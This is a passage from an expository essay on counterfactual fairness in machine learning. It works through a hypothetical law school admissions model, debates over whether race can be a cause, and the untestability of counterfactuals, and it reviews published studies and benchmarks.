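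Their technical objection is to modularity, the assumption that one can change a single causal relationship in a model without changing the others. Pearl's three-step calculation relies on this assumption when it replaces whatever produced A and keeps the other equations.

They also argue that isolating the trait would defeat the purpose. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes is irrational, and perhaps unkind, but Hu and Kohler-Hausmann don't regard this as the same kind of wrong as sex discrimination, because earlobes have no social meaning. Sex needs protection because of the expectations and practices surrounding it, and the causal model separates sex from them.

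Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, ask which theory of race would allow the required change. If races don't exist, as some philosophers hold, there is nothing to change. If race is a product of history and power, they doubt that one can vary it for a single person. That leaves the view that race is a biological trait, which they reject as scientifically outdated. They also reject Kusner and colleagues' appeal to perceived race, because people disagree about what they are perceiving.

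Kasirzadeh and Smart describe counterfactual fairness as changing a person's race while keeping everything else about them the same. The 2017 definition instead lets schooling, tutoring and everything else that depends on the group change with it, so it makes little difference whether we call them effects of the group or parts of it. The objection is most damaging to path-specific versions, which might have to change an applicant's sex while holding their choice of department fixed.

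But the original definition still requires a U that stays the same when the group changes. Suppose our applicant lacks confidence in exams, and being in group 0 partly consists of having teachers who expect little of you. If the lack of confidence is part of U, the hypothetical applicant keeps it. If it comes with being in group 0, the hypothetical applicant doesn't have it, and X₁ is higher. Somebody has to decide which is the case before calculating the score.

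### Race as a higher-level description

Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) give the best answer to the constructivists in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*. They accept that race is a social construction and that nobody can change it without changing its constituents, but they deny that this prevents it from being a cause.

They give the example of a bird that pecks at anything red. When it pecks at a crimson object, it does so because the object is crimson and also because it is red. Both explanations are correct, at different levels of detail. Nobody can turn the object from red to blue without also changing its exact shade, but this doesn't stop redness from causing the pecking. In their view, the mistake is to put red and crimson into the same model as if they were separate causes.

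Mossé and colleagues therefore use two models, a detailed one containing the social and natural facts that make up a person's race and a simpler one containing race itself. An "alignment" specifies which detailed facts count as which race. The simpler model is valid only if it meets a condition they call causal consistency, which requires that changing the detailed facts and then translating the result into simpler terms gives the same result as translating first and then changing the race.

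The law school's equation may fail this condition. Suppose people can belong to group 1 through either of two kinds of upbringing, one of which would add 15 points to our applicant's score and the other 5. X₁ is then either 75 or 65, and the formula (X − 10A)/20 gives either 3.25 or 2.75 instead of the actual 3.0. The ten points in the equation are correct as an average of the two upbringings but wrong for each. If both upbringings added exactly ten points, X₁ would have a single value, 70.

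This answers the claim that causal models can't represent a socially constructed category. It doesn't show which alignment is right, and Mossé and colleagues acknowledge that choosing one involves moral as well as factual judgements. James Woodward, who defines causes in terms of interventions, is less willing to keep race in the model. In *Race as a Cause* (2026), he argues that claims about the effect of race on income or education often rely on counterfactuals that we don't know how to assess. He would rather study the specific mechanisms that produce racial disadvantage. For the law school, this could mean estimating the effect of school funding on test scores. That question is clearer, but the estimate wouldn't show what would have happened to the applicant in another group.

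### What the school must settle before a test

If Holland is right, the school has nothing to validate. A simulation could still produce a value for X₁, but it wouldn't estimate anything, so more data couldn't make it more accurate. The school could still compare the groups' actual scores or run trials of tutoring in each group.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would have the school start with a different kind of diagram, showing which social facts make up the group. People could then argue about which uses of those facts are unfair. That argument is partly moral, and comparing two predictions for the same applicant could not settle it.

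A school that accepts the shorthand view must specify what the change of group includes, when it begins and what stays the same before it can test for counterfactual fairness. Kasirzadeh and Smart list questions for developers to answer beforehand, including what they take race to be, whom they consulted about it, and what justifies keeping almost everything else about a person fixed. The order matters because a school that already knew the predictions in the table above could choose whichever version of the change made its formula look fair.

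If the school decides that the change begins at birth and includes everything group membership affects, X₁ has a definite meaning, at least if the applicant would still have applied. Nobody can observe X₁, so the school has to calculate it from a causal model.

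## Different causal models that fit the same data

To calculate X₁, the school has to choose a causal model. Data can rule out some models, but a predictor may be counterfactually fair under one of the remaining models and not under another.

Suppose 1,000 people from each group apply, and the school records only whether they pass the entrance test. In each group, 500 pass and 500 fail. The school accepts everyone who passes, so changing an applicant's group would change the decision if and only if it changed their test result.

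Suppose also that A is ignorable, so the members of each group are typical of all the applicants. Race and sex often fail this condition, as we saw earlier. But even if it holds and the school has the best possible data, the school can't tell whether its rule is counterfactually fair.

### Three worlds with the same records

At least three different situations, or "worlds", could have produced these records.

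- **World 1:** Nobody's result depends on their group. Half of the applicants would pass in either group, and the other half would fail in either.
- **World 2:** Everybody's result depends on their group. Half would pass only as members of group 0, and the other half only as members of group 1.
- **World 3:** Each person's two results are independent, as if one coin toss had settled the result in group 0 and another the result in group 1.

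The table shows how many of the 2,000 applicants would be of each type.

| Result in group 0 | Result in group 1 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | 1,000 | 0 | 500 |
| Pass | Fail | 0 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Fail | Pass | 0 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Fail | Fail | 1,000 | 0 | 500 |
| Share whose result would change | | 0% | 100% | 50% |

Because A is ignorable, each group contains half of the applicants of each type. The 500 passes in group 0 come from people who would pass in either group (world 1), from people who would pass only in group 0 (world 2), or from 250 of each (world 3). In all three worlds, the school sees 500 passes in each group.

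An ideal experiment, in which someone could assign group membership at birth, couldn't distinguish the three worlds either. In every world, 1,000 of the 2,000 people would pass if everyone were put in group 0, and 1,000 would pass if everyone were put in group 1. If people were assigned at random, about half of each group would pass. A larger experiment would estimate the two pass rates more precisely, but both are 50% in all three worlds.

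An applicant from group 0 who passed was certain to be accepted. If the same applicant had been in group 1, the probability of acceptance would have been 1 in world 1, 0 in world 2 and 1/2 in world 3. The school's rule is counterfactually fair only in world 1.

Bareinboim and colleagues give a medical example that matches worlds 1 and 2. The recovery rate is 50% with or without a treatment, and one patient takes the treatment and dies. Under one model the patient would have died anyway, and under the other the patient would certainly have survived without the treatment. The models make the same predictions for every observation and experiment, but they differ on whether the treatment killed the patient.

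The school also can't tell how to fix an unfair rule, because each world calls for a different one:

| Rule | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everyone who passes | Fair | Unfair | Unfair |
| Accept those who pass in group 1 and those who fail in group 0 | Unfair | Fair | Unfair |
| Hold a lottery | Fair | Fair | Fair |

In world 2, the people who failed in group 0 are the ones who would have passed in group 1. By accepting them, the rule accepts the same people whichever group they belong to, although accepting people because they failed looks absurd. In world 3, no rule that uses the test result is counterfactually fair, because a person's result in one group does not predict their result in the other. More generally, Silva notes that models can agree on all observations and experiments and still allow different sets of counterfactually fair predictors.

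World 2 is hard to believe because we know of no test that works like this. That is a good reason to reject it, but it comes from what we know about tests and people, not from the pass rates, which fit both worlds equally well.

Models in which group membership changes fewer people's results are harder to dismiss. We can build one from world 1 by choosing ten people who would pass in either group and ten who would fail in either group, with half of each ten from each group, and swapping their results in group 1 only. Ten people would then pass only in group 0 and ten only in group 1, so the rule would treat 1% of the applicants differently if their group changed. Both groups' pass rates would still be 50%. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, use the same kind of construction, with an adjustable proportion in place of the ten people. Swapping 500 of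 each type produces world 3, and swapping all 1,000 produces world 2. The records are therefore consistent with the rule treating any share of applicants differently, from 0% to 100%.

### The same problem with exact scores

Exact scores contain more information than passes and fails, but different causal models can still fit them equally well. Silva shows this with an example in which X₀ and X₁ each follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Their correlation, ρ (rho), measures how closely a person's score in one group is related to their score in the other.

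To keep the arithmetic simple, let both scores have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. (Silva's text gives means of 1, but his formulas are those for means of 0.) The predictor is the score itself, Ŷ = X. For a person from group 0 with the score x, the score in group 1 follows a normal distribution with

mean ρx and variance 1 − ρ².

The table applies this to an applicant who scored x = 1, which is one standard deviation above the average.

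| ρ | Mean of X₁ | Variance of X₁ | Range containing X₁ with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | exactly 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.05 to 1.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | −1.20 to 2.20 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1.96 to 1.96 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | exactly −1 |

The actual prediction is 1, so the predictor is counterfactually fair only if ρ = 1. Even with ρ = 0.99, the 95% range would be about 0.71 to 1.27. Worlds 1, 2 and 3 correspond to ρ = 1, −1 and 0.

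Nobody can estimate the correlation ρ from the scores, because we never observe both scores for the same applicant, just as Neyman never observed both crop yields for the same plot. The probability of any set of records depends on the two means and the two variances but not on ρ, so every value of ρ from −1 to 1 fits the records equally well. This is true for any number of applicants, with or without random assignment to groups.

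The predictions also have the same distribution in both groups for every value of ρ, which is why Silva uses the example in a dispute over demographic parity.

The school's equation, X = 10A + U, implicitly assumes that the correlation ρ is exactly 1, because it gives each person a single U that applies in both groups. Silva compares a similar equation with one in which the background term can differ between groups. For the school, this alternative would be X = 10A + U_A, where U₀ and U₁ are two background values for the same person.

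Suppose U₀ and U₁ both have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. Our applicant from group 0 scored 60. If ρ = 1, they would have scored 70 in group 1, as before. If ρ = 0.5, they would have scored 65 on average, with a standard deviation of about 8.7. In that case, the formula (X − 10A)/20, which seemed fair earlier, would have given them an average prediction of 2.75 in group 1, compared with their actual prediction of 3.0. In Silva's words, the difference between the two kinds of equation is "undetectable by experiment".

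### Which parts of an equation can fail a test

The school can still test parts of its equation. If A is ignorable, X = 10A + U implies that the scores in group 1 have the same distribution as those in group 0, shifted up by ten points. If the scores in group 1 were twice as spread out, the school would have to give up the equation. But the alternative with ρ = 0.5 implies the same two distributions, so it would pass this test whenever the school's equation did.

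When Kusner and colleagues proposed counterfactual fairness, they acknowledged that structural equations are "in general unfalsifiable", even when modellers have experimental data on every variable, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same observational or interventional distribution. They advised modellers to check whatever they can, treat the rest as conjecture, and revise the model if new data, such as measurements of a previously hidden variable, contradict it.

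For instance, the school might later measure applicants' confidence before the test and find that it is worth more points in one group than in the other. If confidence is a background variable that group membership doesn't affect, that difference would refute the equation. If the school found no such difference, the value of ρ would still be unknown.

Structural equations can be used without assuming anything about ρ. *Causal Structure Learning* (2017), which reviews methods for working out which variables affect which, calls any claim about how the background terms under different interventions are jointly distributed "in principle unfalsifiable and untestable". Counterfactual fairness usually requires such a claim, but the methods in the review don't.

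### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that cases like the three worlds are closer to the norm than to a contrived exception. They arrange causal information in three layers, which correspond to the observational, interventional and counterfactual distributions described earlier.

A layer "collapses" to a lower one if the lower layer determines everything in it. For the school, the counterfactual layer would collapse to the experimental one if every model that was right about all experiments was also right about all counterfactuals. We could then tell from experiments alone whether a predictor was counterfactually fair. The causal hierarchy theorem is that, for almost all structural causal models, no layer collapses to a lower one.

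Here, "almost all" means that a complete model drawn at random from any smooth probability distribution over models has zero probability of having a collapse. Models with a collapse still exist, just as 1/2 is a possible value of a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, although the probability of drawing exactly 1/2 is zero.

One exception is a model in which Y copies X. Setting X to 1 always gives Y = 1 and setting it to 0 always gives Y = 0, so every unit must respond this way. Similarly, if everybody passed when assigned to group 1 and everybody failed when assigned to group 0, we would know that each person's result depended on their group. If the pass rates were 99% and 1%, we would know only that this was true of at least 98% of people.

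Real mechanisms don't come from random draws, so the theorem doesn't show that collapse is rare in nature. A working light switch comes close to being an exception. But test scores depend on many unrecorded influences, and the same person could plausibly respond to a change of group in many ways.

The proof uses the same kind of swap that turned world 1 into a slightly unfair world. Bareinboim and colleagues take two settings of the background variables that lead to different responses, and exchange the responses with a small probability, in a way that keeps every experimental result the same but changes some counterfactual probability. This works whenever the variables have some non-trivial probabilistic relationship, so the result covers nearly all models.

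The theorem shows that experiments usually leave at least one counterfactual fact undetermined, but they may still determine others. We know that a lottery is counterfactually fair without knowing how anyone's two scores are paired. Ibeling and Icard prove a more specific result for variables with two values. Outside a negligible set of cases, experimental data don't determine the probability that a person would have one outcome under one cause and the opposite outcome under the other, such as passing in group 1 and failing in group 0. This holds even if we know the order in which the variables occur.

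They also ask whether data could confirm an assumption strong enough to let us infer arbitrary counterfactuals from experiments. They call a hypothesis verifiable if some series of tests would almost certainly accept it in the end when it is true, while keeping the risk of wrongly accepting it below a fixed limit. They conclude that no such assumption is verifiable, even if the researcher can see results from every conceivable experiment.

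### Assumptions that choose between the worlds

Bareinboim and colleagues' theorem means that a conclusion about one layer requires knowledge of that layer or a higher one. They stress that causal inference is still possible. A researcher can supply this knowledge as an assumption, and a modest assumption is sometimes enough to identify a counterfactual quantity.

One such assumption is monotonicity, which for the school would mean that belonging to group 1 never turns a pass into a fail. Monotonicity excludes worlds 2 and 3 because both contain people who would pass only in group 0. Since the pass rates are equal, nobody can pass only in group 1 either, which leaves world 1. If the pass rates had been 50% in group 0 and 60% in group 1, monotonicity would imply that exactly 10% of applicants would pass only in group 1.

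The school could refute monotonicity by finding a lower pass rate in group 1, again assuming that A is ignorable. Equal pass rates don't confirm monotonicity, because worlds 2 and 3 also have equal pass rates. To defend monotonicity, the school would need to know why group membership matters. If its only effect were extra tutoring, monotonicity might be plausible. It would be less plausible if some applicants had found an inspiring teacher at a school they would never have attended as members of group 1.

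*Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) argues that anyone who takes the completeness of a causal model seriously has to treat the potential outcomes as independent of one another. In the pass-or-fail test, assuming independence would select world 3, where the school's rule is unfair. With the same records, the school would reach the opposite verdict if it assumed monotonicity instead.

In *Counterfactual spaces*, Park, Yang and Icard (2026) have the modeller explicitly choose how the actual and hypothetical worlds are connected. The options range from independence, where the worlds share no information, to full synchronisation, where corresponding events always match. They criticise the usual structural causal models for making the two worlds as similar as possible by definition. Their approach makes the choice easier to see, but it doesn't help the school decide how similar the worlds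 should be.

In *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*, Yang and Bareinboim (2025) describe a trade-off in which models with stronger assumptions can answer more questions but are harder to test. No randomised experiment can measure the probability that the same person would pass in one group and fail in the other, though special experiments can measure some other counterfactual quantities.

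### Dawid's case against counterfactuals

If no data can distinguish the three worlds, perhaps the school shouldn't draw any conclusion that depends on which one is real. The statistician Philip Dawid made a similar argument in *Causal Inference without Counterfactuals* (2000), long before anyone had defined counterfactual fairness. He objects that nobody can check modelling assumptions about counterfactuals against evidence, even though the conclusions may depend on them. He considers counterfactuals unnecessary for predicting the effects of an action, and potentially misleading.

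Dawid distinguishes two questions about aspirin. The first is whether taking it will help the headache I have now. To answer this, I need to know how headaches usually progress with and without aspirin, and a randomised trial can provide both. The second is whether an earlier headache went away because I took aspirin. To answer this, I need to know what would have happened to that particular headache without it. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (2021) explains that the standard calculation for the second kind of question also requires U to have the same value in the actual and hypothetical worlds.

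A rejected applicant who asks "Was it because of my group?" is asking what caused a past event. The answer is no in world 1, yes in world 2, and equally likely to be either in world 3.

Dawid also proposed a principle he called Jeffreys's Law, under which models that no observation can distinguish should lead to the same inferences. The three worlds lead to different inferences about fairness, so a school that followed this principle would not judge its rule counterfactually fair or unfair from these records.

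The school could still study cause and effect without counterfactuals. *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (Dawid, 2021) treats causal inference as help with making decisions and does without potential outcomes. *Causal modelling without counterfactuals and individualised effects* (Höltgen and Williamson, 2024) reduces causal inference to predicting what each treatment would do in a finite population, using only testable assumptions. With these methods, the school could forecast how many applicants from each group it would accept if it dropped the test, or how their grades would change if it offered tutoring, but it could not express the rejected applicant's question.

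### Pearl's reply and the single applicant

Pearl (2000), in *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference*, replied that counterfactuals are as open to testing as ordinary scientific laws. Ohm's law implies what the voltage across a resistor would have been at a different current. Nobody can pass two currents through the same resistor at once, but engineers test the law all the time. Pearl added that data can refute some counterfactual assumptions, including monotonicity and ignorability.

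The comparison with Ohm's law works because engineers can change the current and measure the same resistor again, assuming that it hasn't changed. Pearl suggests a similar test for aspirin. He reads the claim that aspirin cured a headache as a prediction about the same person's next headache, which researchers can check by following people over time. The test requires people to stay the same from one headache to the next, an assumption he considers testable in principle. The school can't run such a test, because an applicant can't grow up a second time in the other group.

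Pearl also argues against Dawid that if a counterfactual conclusion has no practical consequences, it does no harm for it to depend on a false assumption, and if it does have them, we can use them to test the assumption. The school's case seems to be an exception. Whether the school owes a rejected applicant a place is a practical matter, and the decision matters to the applicant. But if the school offers the place, it will learn only what grade the applicant earns as a member of their actual group. All three worlds are compatible with any grade, so the result won't show whether the decision was right.

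Pearl thinks researchers should ask only questions that evidence can answer, but that they may use untestable concepts along the way. Counterfactual fairness with respect to a lifelong attribute meets that standard less well than his aspirin example does.

A better defence of the standard is that some questions about individuals matter even when no experiment can settle them. Kusner and colleagues argue that society should not be satisfied with guarantees of fairness that avoid counterfactuals. Silva, one of those colleagues, shares Dawid's dislike of using counterfactuals where they aren't needed, but notes that even Dawid accepts some uses of them despite the untestable assumptions. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), Dawid says Pearl's structural models work well for the effects of causes but leave "too many ambiguities" when the question is what caused a known effect.

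The disagreement continues in medicine, where some researchers want to use counterfactuals to choose treatments for individual patients. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call this approach "dangerously misguided" and prefer traditional decision theory. Their argument is strong for a doctor choosing a treatment, who can compare how similar patients do under each option. It is weaker for a rejected applicant who wants to know whether the school wronged them. The pass rates are the same whether group membership made no difference to anybody or decided every applicant's result, but every rejected applicant has a grievance only in the second case.

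## Testing a predictor inside an assumed causal model

Researchers usually test for counterfactual fairness by choosing one causal model and calculating the missing outcomes from it. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, explain why they need a complete model. When the data and the causal graph (a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect) don't determine a counterfactual, researchers can still estimate it if they also have the equations, because they can then estimate U. For the law school, the test would go as follows:

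1. Assume a causal model. The school decides which variables affect which, and what kind of equation connects them.
2. Fit the model. The school uses its records to estimate the unknown numbers in the equations, such as how many points group membership adds to a score.
3. Generate counterfactual features. For each applicant, the school infers U, changes A and recalculates the score, as in Pearl's three steps.
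4. Run the predictor on the actual features and again on the recalculated ones.
5. Compare each applicant's two predictions, and report a summary such as the share of applicants whose prediction changed.

Steps 4 and 5 are ordinary computing. The school could carry them out even if a company supplied the predictor and kept its formula secret, because it needs only the predictor's outputs. The uncertainty about the missing outcomes enters in the first three steps.

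### Passing the wrong formula

In an earlier example, belonging to group 1 added ten points to everyone's score, but the gap between the two groups of applicants was only five points, because the applicants from group 1 had lower background values on average. A school that saw only the applicants, and assumed that U had the same distribution in both groups, would fit the equation X = 5A + U. Our applicant from group 0 with a score of 60 would then get these predictions:

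| Formula | Actual prediction | In group 1, fitted equation (+5) | In group 1, true equation (+10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X/20 | 3.0 | 3.25 | 3.5 |
| (X − 5A)/20 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.25 |
| (X − 10A)/20 | 3.0 | 2.75 | 3.0 |

The test passes the unfair predictor, (X − 5A)/20, and fails the fair one, (X − 10A)/20. More applicants would only make the five-point estimate more precise.

The formula X/20 fails under both equations, and it would fail under any model in which changing group changed at least one person's score. That assumption is much weaker than assuming exactly how many points the score changes by, so we can trust this failure more than either pass.

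### The 2017 law school study

Kusner and colleagues ran a test of this kind on real data from a Law School Admission Council survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. The survey recorded each student's race, sex, score on the LSAT entrance exam, earlier grade-point average (GPA) and first-year average grade. The researchers trained four predictors of the first-year grade on 80% of the students and tested them on the other 20%. The table gives each predictor's root-mean-square error (RMSE), a measure of the typical size of its mistakes.

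| Predictor | What it uses | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Race, sex, GPA and LSAT | 0.873 |
| Unaware | GPA and LSAT | 0.894 |
| Fair K | An estimate of the student's "knowledge" | 0.929 |
| Fair Add | The parts of GPA and LSAT that race and sex don't predict | 0.918 |

Fair K comes from a model with a hidden variable K, which Kusner and colleagues call knowledge. K affects GPA, LSAT and the first-year grade. Race and sex also affect all three, but not K. Kusner and colleagues used the data to estimate the strength of these effects and the likely values of K for each student, then predicted the grade from K.

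Fair Add is based on a model in which GPA and LSAT are each the sum of a constant, an effect of race, an effect of sex and an error term. Kusner and colleagues predicted each student's GPA and LSAT from race and sex alone, then subtracted these predictions from the actual values to get a remainder for each. A student who scored three points above the LSAT prediction for their race and sex has an LSAT remainder of +3. Fair Add predicts the grade from the two remainders.

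Both models assume that the hidden part, whether K or the error terms, is independent of race and sex, so any average gap in LSAT scores between racial groups counts as an effect of race. Our school made the same assumption when it arrived at five points instead of ten. The assumption is risky here because everyone in the survey had already been admitted to law school.

Making the predictor fair reduced its accuracy somewhat. *Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2023) also tested a baseline that gives every student the same grade. Among 20,412 students from the survey, the RMSE was 0.952 for this baseline, 0.932 for the predictor based on knowledge and 0.896 for the one that used every variable. The knowledge-based predictor therefore kept only about a third of the improvement over the baseline that using every variable gave.

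To test Full and Unaware for fairness, Kusner and colleagues assumed that the model with knowledge was true. They used the fitted model to generate data with the students' actual race and sex, and again with a different race or sex, and plotted the distribution of predicted grades for each. For Full, the distributions differed for every change they tried except a change of sex. Unaware showed a similar pattern but came closer to being fair.

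The result for sex follows from the fitted model. The GPA weights were 0.93 for men and 1.06 for women, and the LSAT weight was 1.1 for both, so changing a student's sex in the model hardly changed their features. If the men and women who reach law school differ in ways the survey didn't record, these weights could be wrong, which would make the plots wrong too.

Matching plots would also not be enough to show that the predictor meets the definition. As with the four pupils in the arithmetic trial, two distributions can be identical even though every individual's prediction has changed.

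Kusner and colleagues anticipated the complaint that they had tested their method on a model that obeyed their own assumptions. They replied that researchers normally assess causal methods this way, and that they wanted to see how the predictors behave with limited data when the assumptions hold. That is a fair defence of the experiment, but it means the plots can't show whether Full would have treated the actual students differently had they been of another race.

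### Three levels of assumption

Kusner and colleagues distinguish three levels of assumption, from weakest to strongest. At Level 1, the predictor uses only recorded features that are not descendants of A. The modeller needs to know which features A affects, but doesn't need any equations. Kusner and colleagues believed that race and sex affected both GPA and LSAT, which left them no features to use at this level.

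Level 2 adds hidden variables such as K, which influence the recorded features without completely determining them, so the modeller can infer a range of likely values for K from a student's record. At Level 3, where Fair Add belongs, the equations and error terms together determine every feature exactly, so the modeller can calculate the error terms from the student's record.

Fair Add, the Level 3 predictor, had a lower error than Fair K, the Level 2 predictor (0.918 against 0.929). Fair Add keeps more of the information in GPA and LSAT, and extra information can improve predictions whether or not it is free of the influence of race. The lower error therefore doesn't mean that Level 3's stronger assumptions are closer to the truth.

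A predictor that is fair in one of these models may not be fair in the other. In the model with knowledge, changing a student's race multiplies their expected LSAT score instead of adding to it. If the change raised expected scores by 20%, it would add 10 points for a student expected to score 50 and 14 points for one expected to score 70. Fair Add makes the same adjustment for both students, so it would not completely remove the effect of race.

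The modeller also names the hidden variables. In a second example, Kusner and colleagues analysed 38,609 records of men New York police stopped in 2014. Police arrested 12.1% of the white men and 19.8% of the Black Hispanic men. The model has a hidden variable called "criminality", which is independent of race and affects whether a man has a weapon and whether police search him, use force against him or arrest him. With this model, they could calculate which of the men police would have arrested if all of them had been white. They say they don't claim a solid theoretical basis for the model. The data can show that these events tend to occur together, but not that something about the men themselves is the reason.

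### Predictors that are fair by construction

A Level 1 predictor doesn't need a test because it uses no descendants of A, which makes it counterfactually fair whatever the equations are. For example, it would be fair in all three of the worlds that fit the school's pass rates.

But calling a feature a non-descendant of A is a causal claim, and checking whether the feature correlates with A can't prove or disprove it. In world 2, the pass rates were the same in both groups even though group membership determined every applicant's result. A feature that A doesn't affect can also correlate with A because of how people enter the sample. Race probably doesn't affect a student's month of birth, but month of birth would be little help in predicting grades.

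Ma and colleagues show how a single mistake in the graph can undo the guarantee. In their example, race affects education, education affects salary, and salary affects the kind of car a person buys. A modeller who reverses the last relationship, thinking that the car affects salary, will wrongly treat the car as a non-descendant of race.

Suppose changing race from 0 to 1 would raise education, salary and car price by one unit each, and the predictor is education + ½ car price − race. In the mistaken graph, the rise in education and the change in race cancel out, so the prediction stays the same. In the true graph, car price also rises, so the prediction rises by ½.

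The choice of protected attributes also matters. A mother's race affects her child's race but is not a causal descendant of it, so a predictor could use the mother's race and still satisfy the definition. Kusner and colleagues argue that the problem in that case is the list of protected attributes, which should include the mother's race.

Constant predictions and coin flips avoid all of these problems, but the school would learn nothing about its applicants from them.

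### Checking the causal model against data

Data can reveal some errors in a causal graph. Suppose the school believes that group membership affects first-year grades only through the test score, and that nothing else influences both the score and the grade. Then applicants with the same score should have the same distribution of grades in both groups. If thousands of applicants scored 60, and their first-year grades averaged 3.1 in group 0 but 2.8 in group 1, the school would have to reject this graph.

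The school could repair the model by adding a direct effect of the group on grades, or a hidden cause of both scores and grades, such as knowledge. Either change would remove the contradiction, but the data on group, scores and grades would not show which was right. The two repairs can lead to different fair predictors, as in the 2017 examples of the car insurer and the university.

If the grades had matched, the graph would have fit the records, but so would other graphs. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* notes that three variables in a chain imply the same independence whether the arrows run forwards, backwards or outwards from the middle. In two of those graphs, the test score is not a descendant of the group. We can rule out both because a test score can't affect an applicant's race, but we know that from background knowledge, not from the records. *When Worlds Collide*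 (Russell, Kusner and colleagues, 2017) gives a harder example about students' chances of graduating, in which people might disagree over whether race affects hours of study directly or only through the need to take a job.

Large graphs imply many independences, and real data will usually contradict a few of them. *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test* (2023) proposes a way to judge whether a graph has too many contradictions. A researcher counts them, then repeatedly shuffles the variable names on the graph at random and recounts. If a large share of the shuffled graphs have as few contradictions as the original, the expert who drew it did little better than chance. A graph with fewer contradictions than nearly all of its shuffled versions has some support, though several of its arrows may still be wrong.

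A graph with an arrow between every pair of variables implies no independences for the test to check. The school's simplest model, in which the group affects the score, is such a graph. The school can still compare the spread of scores in the two groups, or measure part of U later, but neither check shows how each person's two potential scores are paired.

### Benchmarks with known counterfactuals

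Researchers can avoid the problem of missing outcomes by simulating people. They write the equations, generate a dataset, and calculate what would have happened to each simulated person had they belonged to the other group. *Learning Counterfactually Fair Models via Improved Generation with Neural Causal Models* (2025) uses simulated insurance customers whose U follows a normal distribution, so researchers can calculate the exact counterfactual distributions and compare a method's estimates with them.

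Such benchmarks can expose a method that fails even when its assumptions are true. They can also show what happens when an assumption is false. Ma and colleagues generated data from a known model and gave two existing methods either the correct graph or one with some arrows reversed. For the method that predicts from non-descendants and hidden variables, they found:

| Graph given to the method | RMSE | Distance between counterfactual predictions |
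|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.34 | 3.07 |
| Some arrows reversed | 1.30 | 3.79 |

The distance measures how far apart the distributions of predictions are under different values of the protected attribute, so it is zero for a fair predictor. With the wrong graph, the predictor became slightly more accurate and less fair, because it used a feature that the attribute affects. A researcher who chose between the two graphs by accuracy would have picked the wrong one.

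Karvanen and colleagues simulated a bank's customers to test three models that predict the risk of default. Model A could use any variable, model B could not directly use gender or ethnicity, and model C could use only variables other than gender and ethnicity that directly affect default. For each of 1,000 customers, they calculated the predicted risk for every combination of gender and ethnicity, and took the difference between the highest and the lowest.

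| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers with no difference | 18% | 27% | 100% |
| Customers with a difference below 0.01 | 90% | 94% | 100% |
| Median difference | 0.00031 | 0.00032 | 0 |
| Largest difference | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0 |

Models A and B were nearly fair for most customers, but model A's predicted risk for one customer varied by 57 percentage points, which an average would have hidden. Model C was certain to get a perfect result because Karvanen and colleagues used a path-specific definition that holds the direct causes of default fixed, and those are model C's only inputs. Under the 2017 definition, the inputs that depend on gender would change with it, so model C could fail.

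The designer of a benchmark can also affect which method performs best. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* describes simulated data built "to intentionally expose the information loss inherent in causal methods". The outcome depends partly on a feature unrelated to the protected attribute, and methods such as Fair K do badly because they ignore it. But this feature is a non-descendant of the protected attribute, and the general algorithm that Kusner and colleagues proposed allows such features as inputs. The benchmark therefore shows a weakness of using hidden variables alone, not of every causal method.

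*CausalProfiler* (Panayiotou, Poinsot and colleagues, 2025) argues that testing methods on a handful of hand-made datasets leads to conclusions that may not hold for other datasets. Its program draws causal models at random from a class that the researcher describes, and generates data, questions and correct answers from each one. A method that does well across the class is more trustworthy than one that does well on a single example. We would still need a reason to think that some model in the class is close to the truth about real law school applicants.

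Studies of real people have no correct answers to compare with, so researchers often borrow a causal model from earlier work. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (2026), which tests for average effects, uses graphs from earlier papers to measure unfairness in three real datasets. In 2023, Ma and colleagues compared methods on the law school data by assuming that the 2017 model that includes knowledge as a variable was the true one, although Kusner and colleagues had told readers to treat such models as provisional.

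*Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses the same survey with a different causal model, which a program fitted on the assumption that nothing in the data affects race or gender. The same student can therefore have different counterfactual LSAT scores in different papers. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) says its method requires no particular causal assumptions as long as the generated counterfactuals are reliable, but this can't be checked for real people because their counterfactual outcomes are never observed.

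### Requiring fairness in several models

Since nobody knows the true causal model, Karvanen and colleagues suggest that a predictor should be fair under every reasonable one, and that failing under even one counts against the predictor. This rule is cautious, but very few useful predictors can satisfy it.

In the two equations for the law school, being in group 1 adds either five or ten points to an applicant's score. A predictor that is fair under the first equation must predict the same grade for an applicant from group 0 who scored 60 and one from group 1 who scored 65. Under the second, the matching score in group 1 is 70. A predictor that is fair under both must therefore give equal predictions to applicants from group 1 with 65 and 70, and the same reasoning extends to 75, 80 and every further step of five points. If a higher score never lowers the prediction, everyone must get the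 same prediction.

Russell and colleagues observe that, in general, each additional model adds constraints, and in the limit only constant predictors are fair in all of them. They therefore allow a person's prediction to change by up to a small amount, ε (epsilon). When a model gives only probabilities for the hypothetical prediction, the change may exceed ε with a probability of at most δ (delta).

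The formula (X − 7.5A)/20 is a compromise between the school's two equations. Switching our applicant to group 1 would change the prediction from 3.0 to 2.875 if membership in that group adds five points, and to 3.125 if it adds ten. The formula is not exactly fair under either equation, but it is approximately fair under both if the tolerance ε is at least 0.125.

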